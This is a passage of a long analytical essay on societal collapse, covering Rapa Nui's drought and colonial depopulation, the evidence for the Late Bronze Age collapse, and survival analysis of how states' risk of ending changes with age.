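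That is a large reduction for a place that now gets about 1,100 millimetres a year. A drought between 2010 and 2017 cut rainfall by about 370 millimetres, enough to dry out the lake at Rano Raraku. But the estimate for the 1500s is less certain than the range suggests. To estimate rainfall from hydrogen, the team used modern measurements in which the amount of rain explains only about a quarter of the year-to-year variation. The direction of the change is more certain than its size, because the records from both wetlands show a decrease.

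Islanders coped with a lack of rain by collecting rainwater in stone basins, building cisterns, and drinking groundwater that seeps out along the coast. This groundwater takes 10 to 50 years to replace itself, so it would have lasted through a short drought. Stein and colleagues think a drought of more than a century may eventually have reduced the flow and made the water in some places too salty to drink. They say the population nevertheless stayed stable, but they base this on other people's research, including the genome study and the garden survey.

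Society did change during these years. Under the old system, people who could trace their descent from the first settlers held the most power, and the moai represented deified ancestors. By the early 1600s the cult of the Tangata Manu, or birdman, had emerged, in which men won a chief's power through a ritual athletic contest. The island's spiritual centre moved from the statue quarry to Rano Kao, whose crater lake was a more dependable source of water. Some farmers also abandoned their fields or used them less in the early 1600s.

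Lima and colleagues see these changes as a response to the first of the two population declines they identify. They think the islanders adopted a simpler political system because it needed less labour and fewer resources. This is a serious argument for a crisis before contact, but it differs from Diamond's because they treat deforestation as a result of population pressure and "not a cause in itself of population collapse". They blame a drying climate combined with a population already close to the limit of its food supply.

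Their evidence for the role of climate also has a weakness. They had no direct record of rainfall on Rapa Nui, so they used a reconstruction of La Niña, a recurring cooling of the tropical Pacific. By their own figures, La Niña explains only about 12 per cent of the variation in the island's rainfall in modern records. The new evidence from leaf wax supports their account better than their own climate data did, at least on the timing of the drought.

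The remaining dispute is therefore narrower than the popular one between ecocide and harmony with nature. Both sides accept that the islanders lost their forest, farmed a difficult island with skill, changed their religion and built fewer monuments over time. They disagree about whether the drought also killed many people. The genomes do not rule out a population loss of less than half, spread over generations, and there are too few radiocarbon dates to confirm or exclude it. What happened to the ahu and their chiefs looks like a transformation, since it took more than a century and the islanders kept their language and their farms.

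### Slave raids, smallpox and 110 survivors

The disaster after European contact is much better documented. Roggeveen's sailors shot dead 10 to 12 islanders soon after landing, and later visitors brought diseases to which the Rapanui had no immunity. In 1862 and 1863, slave raiders from Peru kidnapped about a third of the population. Other countries protested and Peru agreed to send the captives home, but most had already died or died on the voyage. The few who returned brought smallpox to the island.

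Jean-Baptiste Dutrou-Bornier, a French captain who had escaped a death sentence in Peru for arms trafficking, first came to the island in 1866 with a group of missionaries. *Wild Horse One* (Pitts, 2026) describes how he returned two years later with gambling debts and a plan to make money from wool. He seized the islanders' land for sheep and shipped the people he had dispossessed to work on plantations elsewhere. By 1877 only 110 Rapanui were left on the island.

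Marshall writes that little more than 100 people remained when Palmer visited in 1868. A date of 1877 is more plausible for that figure, because many islanders left for Tahiti and Mangareva in 1871, which would have been impossible if the population had already been that small.

If about 3,000 people lived on Rapa Nui before the raids, the island lost 96 per cent of them in 15 years. Not all of them died, since some emigrated or were forced to leave. Even so, the loss was proportionally larger and much faster than the one the ecocide thesis describes. By Diamond's own definition, Rapa Nui collapsed in the 1860s and 1870s, mainly because of what outsiders did.

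### The sheep ranch

By 1875 Dutrou-Bornier claimed to own more than 4,000 sheep, about as many cattle, 300 pigs and 20 horses. Chile annexed the island in 1888, after a navy captain, Policarpo Toro, obtained an agreement signed by 12 islanders. The ranch passed through several owners and did especially well in the first half of the twentieth century under Williamson, Balfour, the Chilean branch of a British company.

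The managers wanted as much grazing land as possible and also claimed they had to protect the animals from theft. Islanders who had not emigrated had to leave their homes and gardens and live in one settlement, Hanga Roa, behind a wall that the authorities policed. In 1954 the island had 845 Rapanui and 35,000 merino sheep. The wall stayed in use until 1966.

The ranch needed some workers to herd the animals on horseback and to dip and shear the sheep. We don't know how many islanders did this work, but a rough calculation suggests that most were not needed for most of the year. If a man with hand shears can shear 70 sheep a day, 25 men could shear all 35,000 in 20 working days. Herding and dipping would require more workers, some of them all year round, but probably still only a few dozen out of 845 people.

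The owners' treatment of the islanders also suggests that the ranch mainly needed Rapa Nui's grass rather than their labour. Dutrou-Bornier sent islanders abroad when he could have kept them as workers, and the later managers fenced them off from the land. According to Pitts, islanders bred horses to sell because other income was hard to find, which would be odd if the ranch had offered plenty of paid work.

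In 1914 the islanders revolted, led by a religious visionary named María Angata. They took the company's cattle and demanded their land back. The revolt ended when a Chilean warship arrived and its crew arrested the leaders. As long as Chile would send sailors, the company's managers could keep control without the islanders' consent and without being stronger than them.

The ranch years therefore show that a people can survive without controlling their own affairs, a distinction missing from the ecocide thesis. Between 1877 and 1954, the number of Rapanui on the island rose almost eightfold, while an outside company ran most of the island as a sheep ranch. This resembles the loss of influence in gradual disempowerment more than it resembles a collapse, though here the takeover began with violence. In 1966, after another protest movement, Chile granted the islanders full citizenship, and they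 could again move freely around their island.

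## What happened at the end of the Bronze Age in the eastern Mediterranean?

The states of the eastern Mediterranean around 1300 BC were closely connected, unlike Rapa Nui, whose people had almost no contact with anyone else for centuries. Their kings wrote to one another, married one another's daughters and bought one another's metal. By 1100 BC several of these states had vanished and others had shrunk. Some scholars think the links between the states contributed to their collapse.

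Egypt and the Hittite Empire were the great rivals. Egypt also ruled the southern Levant, roughly today's Israel, Palestine and western Jordan, while the Hittites controlled much of what is now Turkey and northern Syria from an inland capital, Hattusa. According to *Why the Bronze Age collapsed* (Fitzsimmons, 2026), the two powers brought tens of thousands of soldiers and more than five thousand chariots between them when they fought at Kadesh, in Syria. Assyria and Babylonia lay further east, in what is now Iraq. Ugarit, a rich port on the Syrian coast, was a small kingdom subject to the Hittites. Cyprus, called Alashiya in letters of the time, had its own king. Mycenaean Greece contained several kingdoms, each run from a palace where clerks kept accounts on clay tablets in the Linear B script.

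All of them used bronze, which is about nine parts copper to one part tin. Much of the copper came from Cyprus, but the tin came from much further away, some of it probably from central Asia. A ship that sank off Uluburun, on the south coast of Turkey, in the late fourteenth century BC was carrying about ten tonnes of copper and one tonne of tin. A Greek king who wanted swords therefore depended on distant mines and ports that he did not control, while his farmers could get by with much less from abroad.

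### The Sea Peoples and the "perfect storm"

The historian Robert Drews gave the classic account in 1993. He wrote that the eastern Mediterranean lost almost every significant city within forty or fifty years, around 1200 BC, and that people never returned to many of them.

Historians used to blame the Sea Peoples, a modern name for several groups of raiders and migrants. The main source is an inscription of the pharaoh Ramesses III in his temple at Medinet Habu. He claimed these peoples had devastated the Hittites, Carchemish, Cyprus and other lands before he defeated them in the eighth year of his reign.

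The archaeologist Eric Cline, who named his book *1177 B.C.: The Year Civilization Collapsed* (2014) after that year, doubts that the Sea Peoples could have done so much damage alone. In a passage quoted in *Crisis in Context* (Knapp and Manning, 2016), he argues that drought, earthquakes, rebellions and the failure of linked institutions came together in a "perfect storm". He and Kemp describe a cascade in which trouble in one kingdom also weakened its trading partners.

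The historian Bret Devereaux still thinks the Late Bronze Age collapse was the closest the Mediterranean world came to an end of civilisation. In A Collection of Unmitigated Pedantry's *Collections* (2026), he judges it considerably worse than the fall of the western Roman Empire, though less complete than scholars once thought.

### How many cities burned?

Burnt cities are the main physical evidence for the classic account, so Millek checked the excavation reports in *Destruction and Its Impact on Ancient Societies* (2023). He collected 153 destructions at 148 sites that scholars had dated to around 1200 BC, and rejected 94 of them, or 61 per cent. The date was wrong in 33 cases. Scholars had assumed a destruction from slight evidence, such as a patch of ash, in another 35. The other 26 were false citations, where scholars repeated a claim that the excavations do not support.

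Some of the mistakes were large. Drews dated a destruction at Kaman-Kalehöyük, in Turkey, to about 1200 BC, but it happened in the mid-eighteenth century BC. The supposed fire at Maroni, on Cyprus, was debris from pressing olives. An ashy layer at Tyre probably came from cooking. Even Kadesh was on the list only because one scholar had named it without evidence and Drews had repeated the claim.

That leaves 59 destructions, and most were limited. Only eight affected a whole site, while 19 involved a single building. Millek attributes ten at least partly to warfare but cannot identify a cause for 36.

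Millek attributes just two of the destructions to earthquakes, which is a problem for part of Cline's explanation. Cline and the geophysicist Amos Nur had proposed an "earthquake storm", a series of large earthquakes between about 1225 and 1175 BC, though they never thought it could have ended the Bronze Age by itself. Joseph Maran, an archaeologist who has worked at the Greek palace of Tiryns, considers earthquakes likely there and at nearby Midea. But Millek finds no sign of one at Tiryns, and points out that excavators recovered fifty weapons, mostly arrowheads, from the ruins of Midea.

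The figure of 61 per cent is easy to misread, because the misdated destructions usually did happen, but at a different time. About a dozen of those in the southern Levant date to between 1150 and 1100 BC. Lachish and Azekah, for example, burned from end to end around 1130 BC, about two generations after Ugarit was destroyed. These later destructions are strong evidence against a single disaster in 1200 BC, but they fit a century of intermittent violence very well.

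Fires are also a poor measure of how much a society lost. Only 12 of the 59 confirmed destructions were in Greece, yet Greece lost all its palace governments. The people of Nichoria, in the south-west, abandoned their town although it had not burned.

Besides correcting Drews, Millek's audit challenges Knapp and Manning, who were already sceptical of the classic account. They listed seven sites on Cyprus where they said people had destroyed monumental buildings, but Millek accepts none of them as a clear case. For instance, he thinks the evidence from Enkomi is ambiguous, and that the fire at Kalavasos was probably an accident while squatters lived there, after the townspeople had left.

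### Seven ships off Ugarit

Ramesses III had reason to exaggerate the strength of the Sea Peoples, since it made his victory more impressive. Excavations contradict part of his list of the places they destroyed. Nobody has found evidence of destruction at Carchemish, on the Euphrates, where a branch of the Hittite royal family went on ruling. On Cyprus, which he also listed, some of the main towns grew more important. Knapp and Manning conclude that the Sea Peoples were a symptom of the crisis. Some of these groups appear in documents from as early as the fourteenth century BC, so they had been around for well over a hundred years without bringing down an empire.

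Letters from Ugarit seem more reliable. In one, the king of Ugarit tells the king of Cyprus that seven enemy ships have arrived and set fire to his towns while his army is in Hittite territory and his fleet is off the coast of Lukka, in south-western Turkey. In another, an official on Cyprus warns him that twenty more ships are on their way. These fleets are small for a catastrophe, which suggests that Ugarit was in danger mainly because its own forces were away.

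Knapp and Manning argue that nobody can assign the letter about the seven ships to Ugarit's final years. Historians long believed that it came from the city's last days because excavators had found it in what looked like a kiln, apparently about to be baked when the attackers broke in. But the kiln turned out to be an oven that squatters built after the palace fell, and the tablet had probably been stored upstairs in a basket that dropped when the floor gave way.

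The city clearly ended in an attack. Archaeologists found dozens of weapons scattered in its streets and open spaces, and signs of burning in every area except one southern quarter. The best estimate for the attack is between about 1193 and 1186 BC, or some 11 years earlier on a different Egyptian chronology. This range is based on a letter from an Egyptian official whose dates are known, so strictly it gives only the earliest possible time for the attack.

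### Three dry years in central Anatolia

Egyptians and Hittites were writing about grain shortages well before 1200 BC. The Hittite queen Puduhepa asked Ramesses II to take the livestock in her daughter's dowry because she had no grain to feed it. Ramesses's successor, Merneptah, claimed that he had sent grain "to keep alive the land of Hatti", the Hittite kingdom. Scholars often take these texts as evidence of a long drought, but the archaeologist Cyprian Broodbank reads them as signs of strength, because they are the earliest records of people shipping grain in bulk over long distances. Both readings could be right, since a kingdom that can import food in a bad year is stronger than one that can't, as long as the shipments continue.

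Most of the climate evidence is poorly dated. One study used pollen from the bed of the Sea of Galilee to argue that a dry period between 1250 and 1100 BC caused the collapse. It had six radiocarbon dates, but none from mud that formed around 1200 BC. Knapp and Manning recalculated the dates without assuming that the mud had built up at a constant rate, and found that the dry period could have been at any time between 1665 and 765 BC. They add that in a review of 94 climate records from the region, none consistently came close to ten-year precision for these centuries.

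Sturt Manning and three colleagues later produced the kind of evidence he had said was missing. *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc* examines juniper timbers from Gordion, about 230 kilometres west of Hattusa. Junipers there grow less in a dry spring and summer, so a narrow ring usually means a dry year. The team used about 18 trees that were alive in 1200 BC. They looked for years whose rings were among the narrowest 6.25 per cent, because about that share of years in modern records from a nearby weather station had too little rain to grow cereals.

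Between 1270 and 1135 BC, unusually dry years came in succession only once, with three in a row from 1198 to 1196 BC, give or take three years. Carbon in the wood of four trees also indicates that conditions had been getting drier for decades. Farmers in the region normally stored enough to survive one failed harvest. In Cyprus Mail's *Tree study shows how drought may have doomed ancient Hittite empire* (2023), Brita Lorentzen, one of the researchers, explains that after three such years people would have had nothing to eat, the state would have lost its taxes, and soldiers would have deserted. Hattusa was far from the sea, and nobody could carry enough grain to it overland.

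This is the best climate evidence for any of the states that fell, but the team does not claim that drought alone ended the empire. The method can miss droughts. In a comparable set of modern junipers, only six of the ten driest springs between 1931 and 2000 produced rings among the narrowest 13 per cent. The Gordion record also contains an earlier run of three very dry years, from 1494 to 1492 BC. The Hittite kingdom outlasted that run by almost three centuries, so three years without a harvest were not enough by themselves to destroy it, though it may have been better prepared then or had fewer enemies.

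Historians don't know exactly when the Hittite empire ended. Its last known king, Suppiluliuma II, came to the throne around 1207 BC, and Ramesses III listed the Hittites among the fallen in his eighth year, which was 1188 or 1177 BC depending on the Egyptian chronology. The earlier date puts the collapse within about a decade of the drought, but the later one allows a gap of nearly twenty years, long enough for a kingdom to recover from a famine and fall for some other reason. Manning and his colleagues prefer the earlier date, which radiocarbon dating independently supports.

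*300 year drought frames Late Bronze Age to Early Iron Age* uses evidence from Syria and Cyprus to propose a much longer drought, lasting about three centuries, with poor harvests and possibly famine. But a study of ancient plant remains from Syria by the botanists Karakaya and Riehl, quoted in the online article *Bronze Age Collapse*, found little sign that crops had lacked water. A drought that long also can't explain why particular palaces burned in a particular decade, and Cyprus prospered through much of it.

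Recent work has concentrated on what caused the dry weather. *Climate variability and the Late Bronze Age collapse in the Peloponnese* (Power and Zhang, 2025) used climate simulations to study southern Greece. Stockholm University's *Unravelling the climate behind the collapse of Bronze Age civilizations* (2026) describes a later study, which concluded that the worst droughts came when several natural climate cycles coincided. According to DW, a slow drying trend that had been turning the Sahara into desert for thousands of years combined with a shorter dry spell driven by the Atlantic. This makes a severe drought across the region more plausible, but it does not help date one to the decade in which a given city fell or show how kings and farmers responded.

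### What ended, and what carried on

Archaeologists now think the royal administration packed up and left Hattusa, and that somebody later burned a number of the empty official buildings. They had long believed that invaders sacked the city. Emar, a Hittite possession on the Euphrates, had a similar end around 1185 BC. Part of the population had already left, and fire destroyed temples and other monumental buildings but spared the houses, including some that adjoined a burning temple. Whoever started these fires chose their targets and may have been rebels, but raiders looking for treasure would also have gone to the temples first.

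In Greece, attackers burned the palaces at Pylos and Midea. At Gla and Dimini, people seem to have emptied the main buildings before the fire, so somebody had planned at least part of what happened there. Linear B disappeared with the palaces because it was a tool for palace accounts and few people outside had any use for it. Greeks did not write again for about four hundred years.

Cline compares the aftermath in different societies in a sequel, *After 1177 B.C.* (2024). Their fortunes varied a great deal:

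| Society | What it lost | How quickly | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ugarit | The city and its kingdom | In one attack | Some squatters in the ruins |
| Mycenaean Greece | Palaces, Linear B and the office of supreme king | A few decades around 1200 BC | The Greek language, farming, smaller settlements |
| Hittites | The empire and its capital | Probably one or two decades | Hittite kings at Carchemish, and small states in Syria and south-eastern Turkey |
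| Egypt | Its territory in the Levant | Until about 1140 BC | The kingdom itself |
| Cyprus | Several towns | 100 to 150 years | Enkomi, Kition, Palaipaphos and overseas trade |
| Phoenician ports | Some of their old trading partners | Gradually | Cities, shipping and trade |
| Assyria | Outlying territory | Mostly in the eleventh century BC | The kingdom, which later built a larger empire |

By Tainter's definition, Ugarit, the Hittite Empire and the Greek palace kingdoms collapsed, while Egypt declined. Cyprus is closer to a case of transformation. As towns such as Maroni emptied, Enkomi, Kition and Palaipaphos became the centres of power, and potters, metalworkers and priests went on much as before. Knapp and Manning suggest that the island escaped the worst because independent merchants already handled part of its trade. These merchants could look for new customers when the old ones disappeared,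 while palace officials depended on an administration that no longer existed.

Egypt lost control of the southern Levant especially slowly. Millek notes in *Destruction and the Fall of Egyptian Hegemony over the Southern Levant* that some form of Egyptian control may have lasted there until the reign of Ramesses VI, around 1140 BC, about half a century after Ugarit fell.

Distance from the capital also mattered. Çadır Höyük, a small town only about 70 kilometres from Hattusa, adapted and stayed in use. With the emperor gone, its people no longer had to meet his demands for grain and soldiers. Whether ordinary people in Greece lived better without the palaces is a separate question that has to be answered with evidence from graves and houses.

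Fitzsimmons objects that drought, famine and invaders cannot explain why the empires never came back. The objection is fair, since rain returned and raiders moved on, yet no Greek king rebuilt the palace at Pylos. It applies less well to Assyria, which recovered and later conquered Egypt in the seventh century BC. The reason a state falls may also have little to do with why nobody restores it. *Climate, peace, and conflict—past and present*, a 2025 review, argues that a changing climate made recovery harder. The people who might have rebuilt a palace may also have found they could manage without one.

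### Did one state bring down the next?

Cline's explanation depends on connections between states, but a cascade is only one of three ways that several states can fail at about the same time. In a cascade, one state's failure helps cause the next. The failures could also have a shared cause, such as a regional drought, that would have brought down each state even without contact with the others, or their timing could be a coincidence. Only the cascade resembles Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which failures spread from system to system.

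Coincidence is harder to rule out than it seems. Suppose five unrelated states each have the same small risk of falling every year and last 300 years on average, and that a new state replaces any that falls. The chance that at least two fall in the same 25-year period is about 5 per cent. Three centuries contain twelve such periods, so the chance that this happens in at least one of them is nearly even. The chance that at least three states fall in the same period at some point in those three centuries is about 5 per cent.

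Whether chance could explain the collapses around 1200 BC depends largely on how we count them. Ugarit was subject to the Hittites, and the Greek kingdoms were close neighbours with the same way of life. If we count Ugarit and the Hittites as one system and the Greek kingdoms as another, two systems failed, which could easily be chance. If we count Ugarit separately, three failed, and chance is a much poorer explanation.

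The strongest evidence for a cascade comes from within these groups. Ugarit had sent its army and ships to help the Hittites, who also demanded food. In one letter, the Hittite king insists on a large ship to carry 2,000 measures of grain to a port in southern Turkey, and calls it "a matter of life or death". If these letters come from the last years, the Hittites' difficulties left Ugarit exposed. The loss of Ugarit may also have hurt the Hittites by depriving them of a fleet just when they needed imported grain.

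Maran proposes a similar sequence for the Argolid, the part of Greece around Mycenae and Tiryns. After damage in the mid-thirteenth century BC, the palaces there began building programmes that overburdened the villages supplying food and labour. When the villages failed, deliveries to the palaces stopped, and the villages could no longer count on the palaces for help. Fighting then spread to neighbouring kingdoms.

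Knapp and Manning find this persuasive but admit that the crucial evidence, from the villages, is missing. Another archaeologist, Oliver Dickinson, doubts that the burden was so heavy. He points out that builders finished some of these projects up to fifty years before the palaces fell, which makes it hard to blame the building work unless it had permanently weakened the villages.

The evidence for a cascade across the whole region is much weaker. Cyprus exported copper to the states that fell, so losing them should have hurt it badly, yet its main towns did well. Carchemish belonged to the Hittite Empire and outlived it. Millek's audit of destructions also finds no confirmed destruction from this time at Tyre, Sidon or Byblos, which weakens the old story of invaders working their way down the coast to Egypt. A cascade through trade could have happened without burnt cities, but it should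 have harmed the trading ports most, and the Phoenician ports were among the places that fared best.

In one version of the theory, drought set off the chain of events. The team that studied the Sea of Galilee pollen suggested that cold and hunger in the north drove people to invade the settled lands further south. Knapp and Manning ask why anybody fleeing a drought would head for Cyprus and the Levant, which are among the driest parts of the Mediterranean. Some migrants did settle there, but far fewer than the theory requires.

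On this evidence, limited cascades are plausible between the Hittites and Ugarit and among the Greek palaces, but nobody has shown that the two cascades were connected. Trade certainly shrank, but this may have been because the palaces that paid for it had already collapsed.

### What dated evidence would settle it?

To show that one state's fall brought down another, archaeologists must first establish which fell first, and the dates are not yet precise enough. If Hattusa emptied in 1195 BC and Ugarit burned in 1190 BC, and each date had a 95 per cent range of ten years either side, the estimates would put the two events in the wrong order about one time in four. With a range of thirty years either side, they would be wrong about two times in five. To bring the risk below 5 per cent, archaeologists would have to narrow each range to about four years either side.

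Archaeologists could sometimes date building work to the exact year using timbers that still have their bark, since the outermost ring shows the year the tree was felled. A beam from the last repairs to a palace would show that the palace was still standing that year and that its occupants could still find builders. Charred grain from the final fire is also useful because it grew within a year or two of being burned, but its radiocarbon date has a wider margin of error.

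The contents of storerooms and workshops could show whether a palace was short of supplies before it fell. If the loss of foreign trade brought down Pylos, there should be fewer foreign jars, less new tin and more recycled bronze from its last ten or twenty years. If the palace was still well stocked on the day it burned, a shortage of imports was probably not why its attackers succeeded. An empty storeroom would not prove there was a shortage, because the attackers may have looted it.

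To test for a shared cause, researchers would need yearly records for southern Greece and the Syrian coast like the one the Gordion junipers provide for central Anatolia. If drought caused the collapses, the states that fell should be those with the worst runs of dry years, whether or not they traded with one another. If instead Greece had good rain throughout the 1190s BC and Pylos ran out of tin a few years after Ugarit burned, the pattern would be hard to explain without a cascade.

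## Do states become more likely to fail as they age?

Better dates for Ugarit and Pylos could show why those two places fell, but not how often states fall in general. A forecaster who wants a base rate needs to know that frequency and whether it changes as states age.

### Three kinds of hazard

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, such as patients, machine parts or governments. Its central measure is the hazard rate, the chance that something will end in the next period, given that it has survived so far. If 100 states reach the age of 150 and 4 fall within the next ten years, the hazard at that age is 4 per cent a decade.

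Very different hazards can produce the same average lifespan. Suppose states last 250 years on average. If every state lasted exactly 250 years, the hazard would be zero until that age, when they would all fall. If the hazard were constant, a 400-year-old state would be no more likely to fall in the next year than a 20-year-old one, just as old carbon-14 atoms are no more likely to decay than new ones. Or the hazard could rise with age, as it does in adult humans.

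With a constant hazard, the share of states that survive for at least *t* years is e^(−t/m), where *m* is the mean lifespan. If the mean is 250 years, about 37 per cent of states (e^(−1)) last longer than that, and about 14 per cent last at least 500 years. Half fail within 173 years, which is below the mean because a few very old states pull the mean up. A state that has already lasted 250 years will, on average, last another 250.

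The last column below uses an invented annual risk of failure that rises steadily from zero to 0.63 per cent at age 200 and then stays there. The mean lifespan is again about 250 years.

| | Fixed lifespan | Constant hazard | Hazard that rises, then levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of ending within ten years, at age 50 | None | 4% | 2% |
| The same, at age 150 | None | 4% | 5% |
| The same, at age 245 | Certain | 4% | 6% |
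| Chance of outlasting 250 years | None | 37% | 39% |

The constant and rising hazards differ most, in proportion, among young states, so researchers need good records of states that failed early to tell whether the risk of failure rises with age.

### Arbesman's empires and Scheffer's states

In 2011, the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman found that ancient empires' risk of falling stayed constant as they aged. He studied 41 empires, which lasted 220 years on average, according to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*. Elam, in what is now Iran, lasted a thousand years. Fourteen empires lasted less than a century, close to the 15 expected from a constant risk and that average lifespan.

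Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires and reached the same conclusion. The empires lasted 298 years on average, with a standard deviation of 310 years. These two figures should be equal if an empire's risk of ending does not change with age. Ciliberti found no significant departure from constant risk in a formal test, but notes that this does not prove the risk is constant. The test was also lenient because he took the mean from the data he was testing.

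In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues found that a state's risk of failing in any given year rose for about its first two centuries and then stayed roughly level. Luke Kemp, who later wrote *Goliath's Curse*, was a co-author. The pattern appeared in both databases they used. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), they analysed 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800 from the Mortality of States (MOROS) database, and 291 from Seshat.

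States age more mildly than people do. A person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years (*Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis*, 2023), so hardly anyone lives past 100. Because the risk for states levels off, a few can last for a very long time.

The findings may conflict less than they seem to. Arbesman took his figures from the political scientist Rein Taagepera, who counted only the years in which a state held more than half of its largest stable territory. Taagepera's *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997) gives a median of 130 years on this measure, with no change over five millennia. If a state spent its first century growing, this measure would leave out most of that century. Arbesman may therefore have measured mainly the later part of states' lives, where Scheffer and colleagues also find a constant risk of failure. Ciliberti's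 empires already averaged about two-thirds of their maximum size when his count began.

### Does a rising hazard mean that states lose resilience?

Scheffer and colleagues interpret the rise as a loss of resilience: older states recover less well from shocks. They suggest that environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality or institutions that take too much from people could be responsible. But which of these, if any, was responsible cannot be inferred from the ages at which states ended. The hazard also depends on how frequent and how large shocks are. An old kingdom may have grown rich enough to attract stronger invaders and still cope with a bad harvest as well as ever.

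Slower recovery from successive crises would be more direct evidence that states lose resilience as they age. Kemp and his colleagues cite the Pueblo peoples of what is now the south-western United States, who went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. Population, maize growing and town life declined each time, and each recovery was slower than the one before. This fits a loss of resilience, but one group of farming societies over six centuries cannot establish that hundreds of states weakened in the same way.

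The levelling off could also hide continued weakening in individual states, because states differ in strength. Suppose half of all states are fragile and half are sturdy. By the age of 200, most of the fragile ones have gone, which lowers the average hazard among those that remain. That drop could cancel out a real increase in each surviving state's hazard.

### How the databases record an ending

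*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes a database that now covers more than 440 states from 3100 BC to 2021. Kemp defines a state as a set of central institutions that take resources from the people of a territory by coercion and impose rules on them. He and an assistant gathered dates from earlier lists, Seshat and an encyclopedia of empires, then checked most of them against other literature. The dates reflect rough agreement among experts about when a state's form, function or independence changed significantly. The end dates don't depend on a measured threshold, such as the loss of half a state's territory.

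An "ending" can be a full collapse of political and economic institutions, but it can also be Rome's change from republic to empire, or a coup that puts a new dynasty on the Chinese throne. When the Qing replaced the Ming in 1644, they kept the examinations for officials and much of the old administration, so by Tainter's definition this was not a collapse, despite the deaths in the fighting. Kemp acknowledges the problem and says the data would be far more useful if they separated collapses from changes of elite. Until someone does this, the hazard of ending is an upper limit on the hazard of collapse, and the two may not change with age in the same way.

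Seshat has a similar difficulty. Under the coding rules in its *Variable Hierarchy*, a polity can end when a neighbour conquers it, which may reflect the neighbour's strength more than the conquered polity's age. In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, a computer simulation of Old World history, about 30 per cent of states fell to internal crises, and growing neighbours annexed the rest.

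Dates are another source of disagreement. Where a start or end is unclear, Seshat's coders use the earliest possible start and the latest possible end, which lengthens the recorded life. In other cases they divide a dynasty in two. The "Early Qing" entry, for example, runs from 1644 to 1796, though the dynasty lasted until 1912. Treating that entry as a complete state gives a lifespan of 152 years instead of 268.

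Elam lasts a thousand years in Arbesman's list and about two thousand in Ciliberti's. Kemp leaves it out of MOROS, along with 29 other polities whose dates or status as states were too uncertain. The excluded polities include the Maya and Rapa Nui, two of the most famous cases of collapse, so new archaeology about them cannot change the MOROS results unless Kemp adds them.

### The states nobody recorded

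The most serious challenge to the ageing result is that short-lived states are missing from the data. Wand (2024) argues in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* that a state that fell within a few years may have left too little for archaeologists to find. Historians may also classify it as a revolt or an interlude, as they might England's eleven years as a republic. Researchers sampled most of the Seshat data at hundred-year intervals, so a state that existed from 1010 to 1090 could fall between two samples.

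If short-lived states are less likely to be recorded, a constant hazard can look like ageing. Suppose 1,000 states each have a 22 per cent chance of falling in any half-century. About 221 fall in their first fifty years and 172 in the next fifty. Suppose also that historians know of a fifth of the first group, half of the second, and every state that lasted longer. Their list then contains 737 states, of which 44 fell in the first half-century, an apparent hazard of 6 per cent. The apparent hazard is 12 per cent in the second half-century and the true 22 per cent after that, so the risk seems to rise with age and then level off.

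Wand fitted a model of this kind to both databases and compared it with the ageing model using AIC, a score that balances a model's fit against its complexity. For MOROS the difference was about 1.1, too small to choose between them. The ageing model did somewhat better on Seshat. Wand does not claim to have refuted Scheffer and colleagues, who had acknowledged a bias against regions with poorly documented states.

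Where early failures are well documented, young governments are not always less likely to fail than older ones. *Cliophysics*, a study of modern African regimes, found that in some countries the risk of failure was high just after a regime formed, then lower, and eventually high again. The comparison with ancient states is loose, because a regime is only part of a state and many of these regimes were in countries that had only recently become independent. Still, the finding gives some reason to suspect that many ancient states also failed early and left no trace.

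It is still uncertain whether states become more likely to fail as they age. If they do, most of the increase in risk comes in their first two centuries.

### Where the figure of 250 years comes from

Glubb's *The Fate of Empires and Search for Survival* (1977) lists eleven great powers, from Assyria to Britain, that lasted between 207 and 267 years. Their mean lifespan is about 238 years, with a standard deviation of only about 18 years, compared with 310 in Ciliberti's larger sample. If empires faced a constant risk of ending and lasted 250 years on average, fewer than one in ten would end between the ages of 207 and 267, so a random sample of eleven would be very unlikely to fall entirely within that range. Only three of Arbesman's 41 empires do.

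The neatness comes from Glubb's choice of dates, which he admitted were "largely arbitrary". He ended the Ottoman Empire in 1570, although it survived until 1922, and the Roman Empire in AD 180, at the death of Marcus Aurelius. He also counted the Roman Republic separately from the Empire, though together his two Roman periods span about 440 years. He mentioned that Babylon under Nebuchadnezzar's dynasty lasted only about 74 years, but treated it as an empire cut short and left it out of the table.

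Historians have objected to a cruder version of the claim, that no empire has ever lasted longer than 250 years. The Cambridge historian Peter Sarris, quoted in *Empires strike back against false 250-year claim* (Williams, 2022), calls it "pure fantasy", since the Byzantine Empire continued for a thousand years after the fall of Rome in the west. This counterexample shows that 250 years is not a maximum, but the figure is still quite reasonable as an average, because it lies between Arbesman's 220 and Ciliberti's 298.

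The United States turned 250 on 4 July 2026. *A test for America's 250th birthday* (New University, 2026) placed the country in decadence, the last of Glubb's stages. But Glubb did not include the United States in his table, and he counted Rome's age from when it came to dominate Italy, some 250 years after the traditional founding of the republic. If the American count began when the country became a great power, around 1900, the supposed deadline would be about 2150.

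### What happens to the forecasts

The 250-year figure also appears in the 2022 forecast that gives the United States or much of the West a 31 per cent chance of collapse by 2033. A constant hazard would give only about 4 per cent over those eleven years. The invented rising hazard in the table gives about 7 per cent, and a similar one with a mean of 200 years gives about 9 per cent. Reaching 31 per cent would require a hazard of about 3.4 per cent a year, at which half of such countries would fall within roughly 20 years. None of the studies of past states found a hazard close to that at the age of 250.

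Even 4 per cent a decade is too high as a base rate for collapse if most recorded endings were changes of dynasty or government. It may also be a poor guide to modern countries. At that rate, about eight of today's roughly 195 countries would end each decade. Hardly any have disappeared since the break-ups of the early 1990s, although many more than eight a decade have had a coup or a new constitution.

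A forecaster can still argue that AI or social media makes the present unusually dangerous, but would then have to base nearly all of the 31 per cent on evidence about those technologies and very little on the age of the United States.

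## Did past states fall because they needed the people they failed?

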